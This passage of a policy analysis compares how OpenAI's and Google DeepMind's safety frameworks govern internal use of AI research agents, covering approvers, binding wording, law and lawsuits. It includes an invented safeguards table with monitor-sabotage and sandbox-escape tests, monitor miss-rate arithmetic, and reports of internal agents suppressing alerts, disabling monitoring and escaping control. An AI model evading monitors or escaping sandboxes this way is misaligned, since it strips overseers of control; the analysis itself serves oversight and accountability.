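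The halt ends when OpenAI writes a standard specifying the safeguards, which could be months before it finishes building them. OpenAI would still have to meet the general requirement for sufficient safeguards during development, but that requirement depends on a judgement about what is sufficient, whereas the halt is a plain instruction. OpenAI does not say it must publish the standard or have an outsider review it. When Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards without issuing a new version of the framework.

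The better reading is that the halt also covers work the Critical model does on other models, because pausing one model while it builds the next would not slow AI research. As with the beta's limit on development, though, OpenAI could argue that the halt applies only to the Critical model itself and that staff may still use it to build its successor.

### A Safeguards Report for an invented agent

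Suppose OpenAI wants 40 researchers to use an agent that designs training experiments and runs them on one computing cluster for up to three days at a time. The agent can propose changes to the shared training code but cannot make them, and it has no internet access. It is High in self-improvement and below High in cybersecurity, and tests show that it can work alone for long periods. The broad reading and the autonomy route both call for a report that covers misalignment. The table sketches the first two parts of that report. The first two dangers in the table come from OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6.2 Astra.

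| Way harm could happen | Main claim | Safeguards | Test and minimum result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alters results or code that later safety decisions rely on | Oversight | A monitor reads its reasoning and actions; an engineer approves every code change | Testers posing as the agent attempt 300 acts of sabotage; the monitor misses none |
| The agent obtains credentials or model weights | Architecture | Credentials that expire daily; no access to other models' weights | The agent fails to escape from weakened copies of its sandbox |
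| The agent misreads an instruction and disables a safeguard | Architecture | Only the security team can change monitoring settings | Testers give 100 ambiguous instructions; no setting changes |
| An employee or intruder steals the agent | Security controls | Two people approve any access to the weights | An outside firm fails to copy them |
| Research moves faster than safety testing | None of the five fits | No successor enters use before full tests | Tests finish before the next model is ready |

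OpenAI would be most likely to leave out the last row, because the company's five claims all concern what a misaligned model might do. Yet the category exists because of speed. The report could describe how far OpenAI has got with the safety research, operations and security that the High threshold is supposed to prompt.

The estimate of the remaining risk depends partly on the number of test attempts. If the monitor catches all 300 attempts, OpenAI can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar attempts. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 attempts without a miss. If the agent attempted sabotage 20 times a year and the monitor missed 1% of attempts, one would get past the monitor about every five years. If the engineer who approves the changes noticed half of those, one would succeed about every ten years. But a flaw subtle enough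 to fool the monitor may also fool the engineer, in which case one would succeed closer to every five years.

The limitations section would have to include the fact that nobody knows whether 20 is the right number. It should also include limitations from OpenAI's own account of its alignment tests. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so tests can make a model look worse than it is as well as better. Monitoring real work reveals only what the monitors can detect, and when a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI does not learn what the agent would have done next. The 300 attempts also came from people, who may not think of the tricks the agent would use.

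The report would describe only the agent's original setup. If OpenAI later let the agent merge its own code changes, OpenAI would be removing the engineer's approval that the first row depends on. The report would no longer describe the agent's setup accurately, so OpenAI would have to review the agent again.

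## Who approves the internal use

After the staff who want to use a research agent finish their documents, Google requires approval from a body it does not name before use can begin. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the panel of experts that reviews the evidence cannot block the decision.

### Google's unnamed approver

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has "the appropriate governance function" judge safety cases, a job previously given to a corporate governance body. "Body" suggests a committee or a board, but a function in a large company can also be a department or a single post. Version 3.1 still uses the older phrase, "appropriate corporate governance bodies", but for those who review updates to the framework itself. The change of wording may mean nothing, but a reader can't assume that a committee approves internal uses.

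Version 3.1 also added a one-paragraph section on governance. In it, Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures, but does not specify which review decides whether a risk is acceptable. frontierrisk criticised the section for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework requires approval from the appropriate governance function, which under its wording could be either an executive who runs AI research or a safety council. If safety reviewers find a research agent too risky and the head of the project escalates the matter to that executive, the executive's approval would satisfy the rule if the executive is the governance function, but breach it if the council is.

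On paper, Google's rule is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. A high-risk internal use may begin only after the governance function has approved it, so a refusal stops the use unless somebody has the authority to overrule it. How much protection this gives depends on who serves as that function. Anyone checking a Google use should ask which body approved it, when, and which version of the risk assessment it read. Version 3.1 does not rule out approval by the team that built the agent, though that would be hard to defend as governance.

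### A decision at OpenAI, step by step

In the previous section's example, 40 OpenAI researchers want to use an agent for training experiments lasting up to three days. Staff first submit the agent's Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a "cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders". The group decides whether the agent has crossed a threshold.

The Safety Advisory Group probably has the most influence when it judges a model's capabilities, because a model found to be below every threshold does not need a Safeguards Report. The group also approves the threat models from which OpenAI derives the thresholds. In February 2026, after a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the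 group, had confirmed this. OpenAI thus used the group's judgement about a capability to explain why a safeguard did not apply.

The 40-researcher agent is High in self-improvement, so the group then reviews its Safeguards Report. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose changes. For this agent, it might ask for 3,000 test attacks on the monitor instead of 300, or suggest starting with ten researchers. OpenAI wants the group's proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

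The recommendation and its reasons then go to "OpenAI Leadership", which version 2 defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. They may reject the group's advice, and version 2 does not require them to write down why. It also does not limit whom the chief executive can designate, so the choice could be the head of the research division that wants the agent.

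### The limits on the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership chooses whether to reappoint them. OpenAI says this is to balance continuity with fresh perspectives, but it also means that members who often disagree with the leadership need its goodwill to be reappointed. Version 2 does not require members to stand aside when their own team's project is under review, a conflict that could easily arise because the members are company leaders.

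The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". There is no voting rule, so the group could recommend a deployment that the chair favored even if every other member opposed it. OpenAI expects the chair's role to rotate.

The most important limit on the group's role is a clause that OpenAI added "for the avoidance of doubt". It allows the leadership to make decisions without the group's participation, and states that the group cannot "filibuster". This could mean only that the group can't block a decision by delaying its advice, or it could mean that the leadership may skip the group whenever it likes. The word "filibuster" supports the narrower reading, because it implies that the group is already taking part, but the permission to decide without the group is not limited to cases of delay.

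On the broad reading, an internal use that began without the group's recommendation could comply with version 2 if the chief executive or a delegate had approved it. A covered use would still require submitting a Capabilities Report first, and a team could not start one by itself because the decision belongs to the leadership. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which is looser than the procedure in version 2.

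### The board's committee

The Safety and Security Committee, which is more independent of management than the advisory group, oversees these decisions for OpenAI's board. When it became a board oversight committee in September 2024, its members were a machine-learning professor as chair, the head of the website Quora, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay releases until its members were satisfied about safety.

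That power does little about models that OpenAI never releases. Version 2 is more helpful because it lets the committee review decisions and require reports from the leadership, and lets the board reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) described the board as already having a veto under the beta framework.

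But the board does not have to approve anything in advance. Version 2 promises the committee visibility into "processes", which need not include notice of each decision, and the company's leaders are not explicitly required to tell the committee when they overrule the advisory group. If the committee learned about the 40-researcher agent three weeks after it started, the board could stop its use, but by then engineers might have merged hundreds of the agent's changes into the training code.

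OpenAI has since reorganised, and the committee now belongs to the board of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganisation, notes that the committee's task is to oversee safety in both "model development and deployment". That wording should cover a research agent whether OpenAI classifies its use as development or deployment. The campaign also writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the for-profit company's actions, including a right to halt releases. If so, the committee is stronger than version 2 suggests, though the example is again about releases.

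### How the two arrangements compare

| | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An unnamed "governance function" | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Can the reviewers refuse? | Yes, if they are the governance function | No, they only advise |
| Independence | Not addressed | The leadership appoints the reviewers; a board committee oversees them |
| Outside input | Experts "as needed" | The advisory group may ask for independent opinions |
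| Records | No explicit rule for individual approvals | Reports, and the advisory group's decision and reasoning |
| Employee access | None mentioned | A summary on request |
| Stopping a use under way | No explicit power | The board may reverse the decision |

OpenAI does better than Google on records, but its rule has a gap. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework mentions a record of the leadership's own reasons only among the things OpenAI promises to publish about "major deployments", which probably would not include a private research pilot. Google says it may use a "record of adherence to the framework" in its annual review of the framework, so it must expect to keep some kind of record, but it does not specify whether this includes the approver's name or reasoning.

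An OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. If the summary showed that the group had advised against an agent, and the employee saw colleagues using it, the employee would know that the leadership had overruled the group or gone ahead without it. The employee could then report a possible violation under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating such reports. But the employee has to know that the agent exists to ask about it, which is less likely with a small pilot.

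Neither company needs an outsider's approval before using a model internally. At OpenAI, an independent opinion is part of the evidence the group considers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, four organisations began assessing OpenAI's safeguards in November 2026. They will report their findings but will not approve uses.

### Stopping a use that has already begun

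Approval is based on what the company knew beforehand, so it also matters who can withdraw it. When the governance function reviews a material change to a safety case, Google DeepMind mentions only one result, a further update to the safety case or the risk assessment. Since the function can refuse a use at the start, it can presumably also end one later, but Google DeepMind does not say so.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is also weak on stopping internal use, apart from the board's power to reverse decisions. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working, it will check the evidence and review the safeguards, but it doesn't commit to suspending the use in the meantime. If a risk develops quickly, the company can ask the advisory group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership, but the group itself cannot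 order a stop.

Since August 2026 OpenAI has had a faster way to stop a model, outside the framework. Monitors escalate likely violations of critical security boundaries to safety, security and research teams. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), these teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The decision to stop a model therefore falls to staff far below the chief executive. IT之家 reported that OpenAI also has a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

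The delay before the order is much longer than 35 seconds. The alert may take 30 minutes and the teams then have another 30, so an agent could continue for about an hour and, at 2,000 tasks a day, complete about 83 more tasks. The method also fails if no alert arrives. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pointed to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

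### Whether the chief executive should decide

OpenAI does not explain why it leaves the decision to an executive, but its framework suggests three reasons. One is speed, because the clause against filibusters is meant to stop the advisory group from delaying the company by failing to reach a view. But this is more a reason for a deadline than for letting the leadership proceed without advice, especially as the group already has a fast track for urgent risks.

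Accountability is a better reason to have one person decide. OpenAI makes that person responsible for "accepting any residual risks", and if a research agent did serious damage, they would find it harder to blame a committee. The same person is responsible for funding the safeguards, so an executive who wants the agent sooner can pay for a better monitor. But accountability requires that somebody can find out who decided, and OpenAI need not disclose the delegate's name or the internal use.

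Another argument for having the chief executive approve internal use is that OpenAI writes that protecting stronger models will take "planning and coordination across the company", and a chief executive can see security, research and budgets together. An outside committee would know less about how researchers use an agent. But the advisory group is also made up of company leaders, so it can draw on much of this knowledge when it gives advice.

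The main criticism is that the person who approves the model also wants it in use. California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closest to this charge. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI has an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and failed to follow internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously. The allegations are unproven, and proving them would not show that an executive approved a particular use against the group's advice.

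The conflict of interest exists whatever the court decides. With an internal research agent, the executive has a strong reason to approve and less fear of embarrassment than with a public release. According to Not For Private Gain, the directors of OpenAI's new corporation may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety decisions. Version 2 has no such limit on what the chief executive may consider. OpenAI could reduce the conflict and still let the executive decide quickly by requiring the executive to give written reasons for overruling the group and to send a copy to the board's committee before the use begins.

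### The dispute over the preparedness team

Under the beta framework, OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models and wrote the reports that decision-makers needed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and had divided its work among existing teams. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of its public share offering.

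OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, according to an 18 August update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at the time of the update.

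The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. Constantin notes that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate areas. The disagreement is about whether they are still one team. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture, but by OpenAI's account, Jain has it.

OpenAI probably did not breach version 2 either way, because version 2 gives no task to a Preparedness team by name. The change could still affect the quality of the evidence. A research agent may be dangerous because it combines skill at AI research with skill at hacking, and specialists who assess these separately could each find it acceptable. Jain and the advisory group would then have to do more of the work of combining the specialists' findings.

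Jain's position also matters for independence, since the advisory group oversees the framework with the leader of the safety organisation. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that the departing head's role would go to an executive in charge of both research and safety teams. If so, the group's main partner in enforcing the framework is also responsible for research progress. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reported that the Preparedness team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, was staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. He may still contribute to reports on research agents, but version 2 gives him no formal part in approving them.

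## How binding the wording is

Both companies make some firmly worded promises, but the wording shows only part of how binding they are, because each company decides for itself whether it has kept them. Google writes that a high-risk internal use will "take place only after" its governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. Approval must therefore come before the use begins, but Google does not define "acceptable". It would be far easier for a critic to show that an approval came too late than that it was wrong.

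### The clauses graded

The table grades the clauses that matter most for an internal research agent. A firm clause commits the company to act, a conditional clause commits it only in certain circumstances, and a discretionary clause lets it choose. Even a firm clause can depend on a standard that is not defined.

| Company | Clause | Key words | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Approval before high-risk internal use | "take place only after" | Firm, but "acceptable" is undefined |
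| Google | Safety case at a research threshold | "will be supplemented" | Firm, with the contents left open |
| Google | Risk assessments at the stealth level | "will carry out periodic" | Firm, but the interval is undefined |
| Google | Factors to weigh in an assessment | "could take into account" | Discretionary |
| Google | Security of the weights | "or we otherwise assess" | Conditional, with an alternative that Google judges itself |
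| Google | Revising documents after a use begins | "may be updated" | Discretionary |
| Google | Telling governments about unreduced risk | "aim to share" | Discretionary |
| OpenAI | Tests before deployment | "every covered model undergoes" | Firm, if the framework covers the model |
| OpenAI | Safeguards at High | "must have safeguards" | Firm, but "sufficiently minimize" is undefined |
| OpenAI | Misalignment safeguards at High in cybersecurity | "Require safeguards" | Firm verb in a list of "guidelines"; "large-scale" is undefined |
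| OpenAI | Contents of a Safeguards Report | "should include" | Expected rather than required |
| OpenAI | Misalignment report for models that can work alone | "potential response" | Discretionary |
| OpenAI | Halt at Critical | "halt further development" | Firm until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard |
| OpenAI | Decisions without the Safety Advisory Group | "can also make decisions" | Discretionary |

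Both frameworks use their firmest wording for procedure and their vaguest for how much risk is too much. The firm clauses apply only after the company has made a classification, such as Google deciding that a use is high-risk or OpenAI deciding that its framework covers an agent.

"Sufficiently minimize" sounds stricter than "acceptable", because minimizing a risk means reducing it as far as possible, but "sufficiently" removes most of that strictness. OpenAI's standard is still easier to check in practice, because its staff are supposed to set a minimum result for each safeguard.

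Many sentences in both frameworks are in the present tense, which makes it harder to tell how binding they are. When Google DeepMind writes that "we conduct" a certain assessment, it could be promising to do so or describing its current practice. It says the framework represents its "current understanding and approach", which favours the second reading. The difference has mattered more since California began requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish.

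### The exits

Google DeepMind calls proportionality "central" to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced a risk enough. For example, a second monitor might halve the number of sabotage attempts that get past the first but slow every experiment by 30%. A reviewer concerned only with risk would ask whether the risk is acceptable without the second monitor. Under the proportionality note, the reviewer may also consider whether the monitor is worth the delay, which can change what counts as acceptable. The note can also support stricter safeguards, because Google wants them to match the expected impact of the risk, and a model that could replace whole research teams would justify very burdensome ones. Google does not explain how to weigh the burden of a safeguard against the expected impact of the risk.

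The exception for security is easier to use. It lets Google settle for matching other developers' protection of similar models, and Google does not have to announce the comparison, name the developers, or check whether matching them raises the overall risk. It may also adjust a recommended security level, for example if a model can do little that public models with weaker security cannot. Another exception applies if Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks, but it is irrelevant to a model Google intends to keep internal.

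OpenAI's comparable exit is the marginal-risk clause. It applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
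- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

These conditions are hard to meet for an internal research agent. OpenAI would have to learn how a rival uses its models internally, and companies disclose little about that. Even if OpenAI had proof that a rival's agents run without monitoring, removing the monitor from its own agent would make that agent more dangerous. The public acknowledgement would also reveal an internal use that OpenAI might not otherwise disclose.

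However, OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards without meeting the three conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards on other companies' models. The conditions do not apply to that step, so the group could decide that a weaker safeguard is sufficient because rivals have already raised the baseline, and OpenAI would not have to announce anything. OpenAI could reply that the group is applying the ordinary standard and has not lowered it, but outsiders could not tell which had happened.

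Either company can also change its rules. Google DeepMind says it may change its approach over time and expects its framework to evolve substantially. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each new version. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document". Its Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. Under the standard decision-making process, the chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, and so can both approve a research agent and change a rule that would block it.

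Neither framework sets a waiting period between adopting a change and relying on it. Amending OpenAI's framework would in one respect be easier than using its marginal-risk clause, because version 2 does not make amendments conditional on overall risk or rivals' safeguards. A short delay would remove most of the temptation to amend a framework for the sake of a particular project. If a new version took effect 60 days after publication, nobody could use it to allow a project due to start the next week.

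### Why the companies leave themselves room

Google's main reason for not committing to specific safeguards is that the science is immature. It describes its framework as based on "early and evolving research" and says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier. OpenAI also warns that many of the techniques in its appendix need further research. This is a good reason not to choose safeguards years ahead. If Google had promised in 2024 to control research agents only by monitoring their written reasoning, it would now depend on a method that Argon can often defeat when it has an incentive to.

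The science is immature, but that doesn't explain all the vagueness in the frameworks. Without any new research, Google could name the body that approves internal uses, or replace "periodic" with "every three months". OpenAI could define "large-scale" by the number of copies of an agent it runs. Uncertainty about the risk could even be a reason for firmer procedures, because a company that cannot measure a danger has a greater need for scheduled checks.

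The companies' other reason is that safeguards achieve little if competitors do not adopt them. Google DeepMind writes that its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI similarly says in its marginal-risk clause that another developer's unsafe system could limit how much OpenAI's safeguards reduce risk. This argument is much weaker for sabotage by a developer's own agent than for theft, because monitoring the agent can help protect the developer's code even if no other company does the same.

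In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the state's Attorney General argues that AI companies, "like any business", are responsible for developing their products safely, and calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". On that view, neither the state of the science nor the conduct of rivals excuses a company that knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson made a version of the argument about competitors when he objected that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The court will have to decide only whether OpenAI broke the law, and the other laboratories' record may not help OpenAI much.

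### What California's Act adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish, and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

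The Act thus gives legal force to whatever a company writes in its framework. If the company writes that a use will begin only after a review, starting early is a violation, but it can hardly violate a clause saying that it "may" update an assessment. This gives companies a reason to write softer clauses, and lawyers reviewing the next version of a framework would probably notice each use of "will".

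A framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. "Extensively" is another undefined threshold, so the first requirement could leave out a 20-person research pilot.

The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially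 higher catastrophic risk. A research agent that switched off its own monitor could meet that description even if nobody outside the company was harmed.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the catastrophic risks covered by the Act as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm, so the legal duty can cover smaller disasters. But "a single incident" describes an agent attacking a power grid much better than it describes research that gradually gets ahead of a company's safety testing, which is the danger behind both companies' research thresholds.

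### Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties, and both Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories write a safety and security framework, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The Act itself allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google and OpenAI, that is far more than California's maximum for one violation.

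The European duties cover internal use weakly because they mainly apply once a model is on the market. If Google releases a model in Europe that its researchers also use, its assessment can take the internal use into account, but the duties are much harder to apply to a research model that Google never releases. In describing its European obligations, OpenAI says it will update its report on a covered model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined, for instance because "integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". Giving a released model permission to change training code could be such an integration.

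New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. Large developers will have to publish a framework, but the law leaves most of its content to them, as California's does. They will also have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline may matter for an internal agent, whose changes could spread through a company's code in 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

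### OpenAI's legal framework and Google's counterpart

OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's Act and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European Code. It describes the Preparedness Framework as covering its own approach, "including in situations where our internal practices go beyond current legal requirements". An internal use that broke the Preparedness Framework would therefore not by itself show a breach of the framework that California requires OpenAI to follow. One could argue that the two belong together, because OpenAI writes that both "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves deployments. OpenAI would probably answer that a cross-reference does not turn every rule in one document into a legal duty under the other.

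OpenAI's processes under the Frontier Governance Framework apply to the models it releases. They cover models in internal use only "in some cases", which OpenAI does not specify, and only for the danger that a model gets around oversight. The limit to that one danger seems narrower than the topic in the Californian Act on which it is modelled, since the Act lists circumvention as just one example of catastrophic risk from internal use. An agent that hides sabotage from its monitor would be in scope, but an obedient agent that speeds up research too much would probably not be.

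Where the framework does apply, parts of it are more precise than version 2. OpenAI does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. When the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use (where applicable)". This implies that OpenAI should not approve internal use when the risk is too high, though it states the rule only for deployment. OpenAI also promises to document why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Listing those conditions would make it much easier to tell when an approval is out of date. Version 2 calls for limitations but does not require a list of such conditions.

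The Frontier Governance Framework has no separate category for AI research. It treats self-improvement as one source of "loss of control", for which OpenAI sets three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it broadly matches a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. It reaches the third if it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI does not assign particular safeguards to the tiers, and it calls them exploratory except for the risks of self-improvement. A model that is good at research but bad at evading detection would apparently stay in the first tier, even if it were High in self-improvement under version 2.

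OpenAI also commits to a stricter process for changing this document. It will present material updates to the board's Safety and Security Committee and publish them, with reasons, in a changelog within 30 days. The 30 days start when the update is made, so OpenAI could change a rule on 1 March, rely on the new wording on 2 March, and publish the change and its reasons on 31 March.

Google's closest counterpart to OpenAI's legal document is version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind mentions neither California's Act nor the European Code in the body of the text, but much of what it added in April, such as the description of internal governance, covers subjects they address. The headings "risk identification" and "risk acceptance determination" also match those in OpenAI's legal document, whose vocabulary comes from the European Code. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not state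 in version 3.1 whether this is the framework that California's Act requires it to follow. If it is, the state could enforce the clause about high-risk internal deployments, and Google would be more tightly bound on internal research than OpenAI, whose legal document has no equivalent clause. If Google relies on another document to comply with the Act, a breach of version 3.1 would be harder to penalise.

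### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's Act, which had been in force for about six weeks. The group claimed that OpenAI lacked the misalignment safeguards that version 2 requires for "large-scale internal deployment" at High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, which its proxy tests had not found in this one. It told Fortune that it was confident it was complying with the law.

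The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. Misalignment safeguards are meant to keep a model from getting past sandboxes and monitors, and the row ties that danger to long-range autonomy. A model that cannot carry out a long plan on its own would presumably not need those safeguards.

The watchdog's reading is closer to the requirement's wording. The requirement already has one condition, that the internal deployment be large-scale, and OpenAI could have added another. Version 2 also addresses long-range autonomy in a separate entry, which lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" for any model that has this ability and is High in any category. If the cybersecurity requirement covered only models with long-range autonomy, it would overlap heavily with that entry, though it would still be firmer.

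OpenAI's defence is also weak because the exemption depends on a test for long-range autonomy, and that test may not be reliable. OpenAI places long-range autonomy among its research categories, which it describes as either needing more work before anyone can measure them rigorously or not causing direct risks themselves. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability High without waiting for proof, but for autonomy it accepted a lack of evidence from proxy tests as enough to avoid the safeguard. A consistently cautious approach would have treated both uncertainties the same way.

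No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the complaint. Three months after it, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under the Act. That document does not require misalignment safeguards for models at a given cyber tier, so anyone bringing a similar complaint now would find it harder to connect the breach to the law. OpenAI has not amended the disputed row in version 2. A team relying on the company's reading would do well to record, before the use begins, which reading it adopted and what evidence it had about autonomy.

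### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which agents escaped control. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the state objects in its filing to "deficient safety procedures" and to misleading statements to consumers and the public. The state relies on two general laws, neither written for AI.

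The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's claim under this law matters more for published frameworks than its other claim, because a company that falsely tells the public it follows certain safety rules may have committed a deceptive practice, even if nothing obliged it to adopt them. The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim does not depend on any promise, so a developer with no framework could also face it.

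The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but it does not name the Preparedness Framework or the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The statements it calls misleading are assurances that OpenAI monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. It makes sense for the state to attack these, because a court can decide whether a monitor was running much more easily than whether OpenAI had "sufficiently" minimized a risk. The Act could still come into the case, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice was unlawful.

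If the state did turn to the Preparedness Framework, the clause most useful to its case would probably be in the security appendix. There OpenAI says it "will require" continuous monitoring of security logs and staff on call at all hours, among other practices, for models with High capability. These controls apply during development, so they could cover models under test, which the deployment rules may not. OpenAI's admission that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face would then be awkward. The company could answer that the controls exist mainly to protect models from theft, or that monitoring can be in place and still miss an event.

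The court orders California seeks in its lawsuit against OpenAI may matter more than the penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI acknowledged as one violation, two defendants would owe about $400,000 in total. Counting each misleading statement, or each person it reached, could produce a far larger sum. The state also seeks the surrender of profits from the alleged violations and an order to stop the practices. Such an order could set requirements for internal testing that OpenAI could not amend by itself, as it can the rules in its framework.

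According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. No court had ruled on either claim when the suit was reported.

OpenAI also has a more specific obligation to California. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes a binding agreement that Bonta signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. If its wording is "each model", the reviews would cover research models that OpenAI never releases, and OpenAI could not drop the commitment by publishing a new framework.

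Google faces a related case. Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The complaint relies on the same law as the state's suit but asks for court orders instead of penalties. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which will be difficult if the practice is an internal use that caused them no direct loss.

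## What OpenAI and Google did in practice

OpenAI stopped or restricted work on its most capable models several times in 2026 and published accounts of what it had done. Readers can use these accounts to compare its conduct with version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which was in force throughout. A 2025 survey provides a baseline.

### What developers reported in 2025

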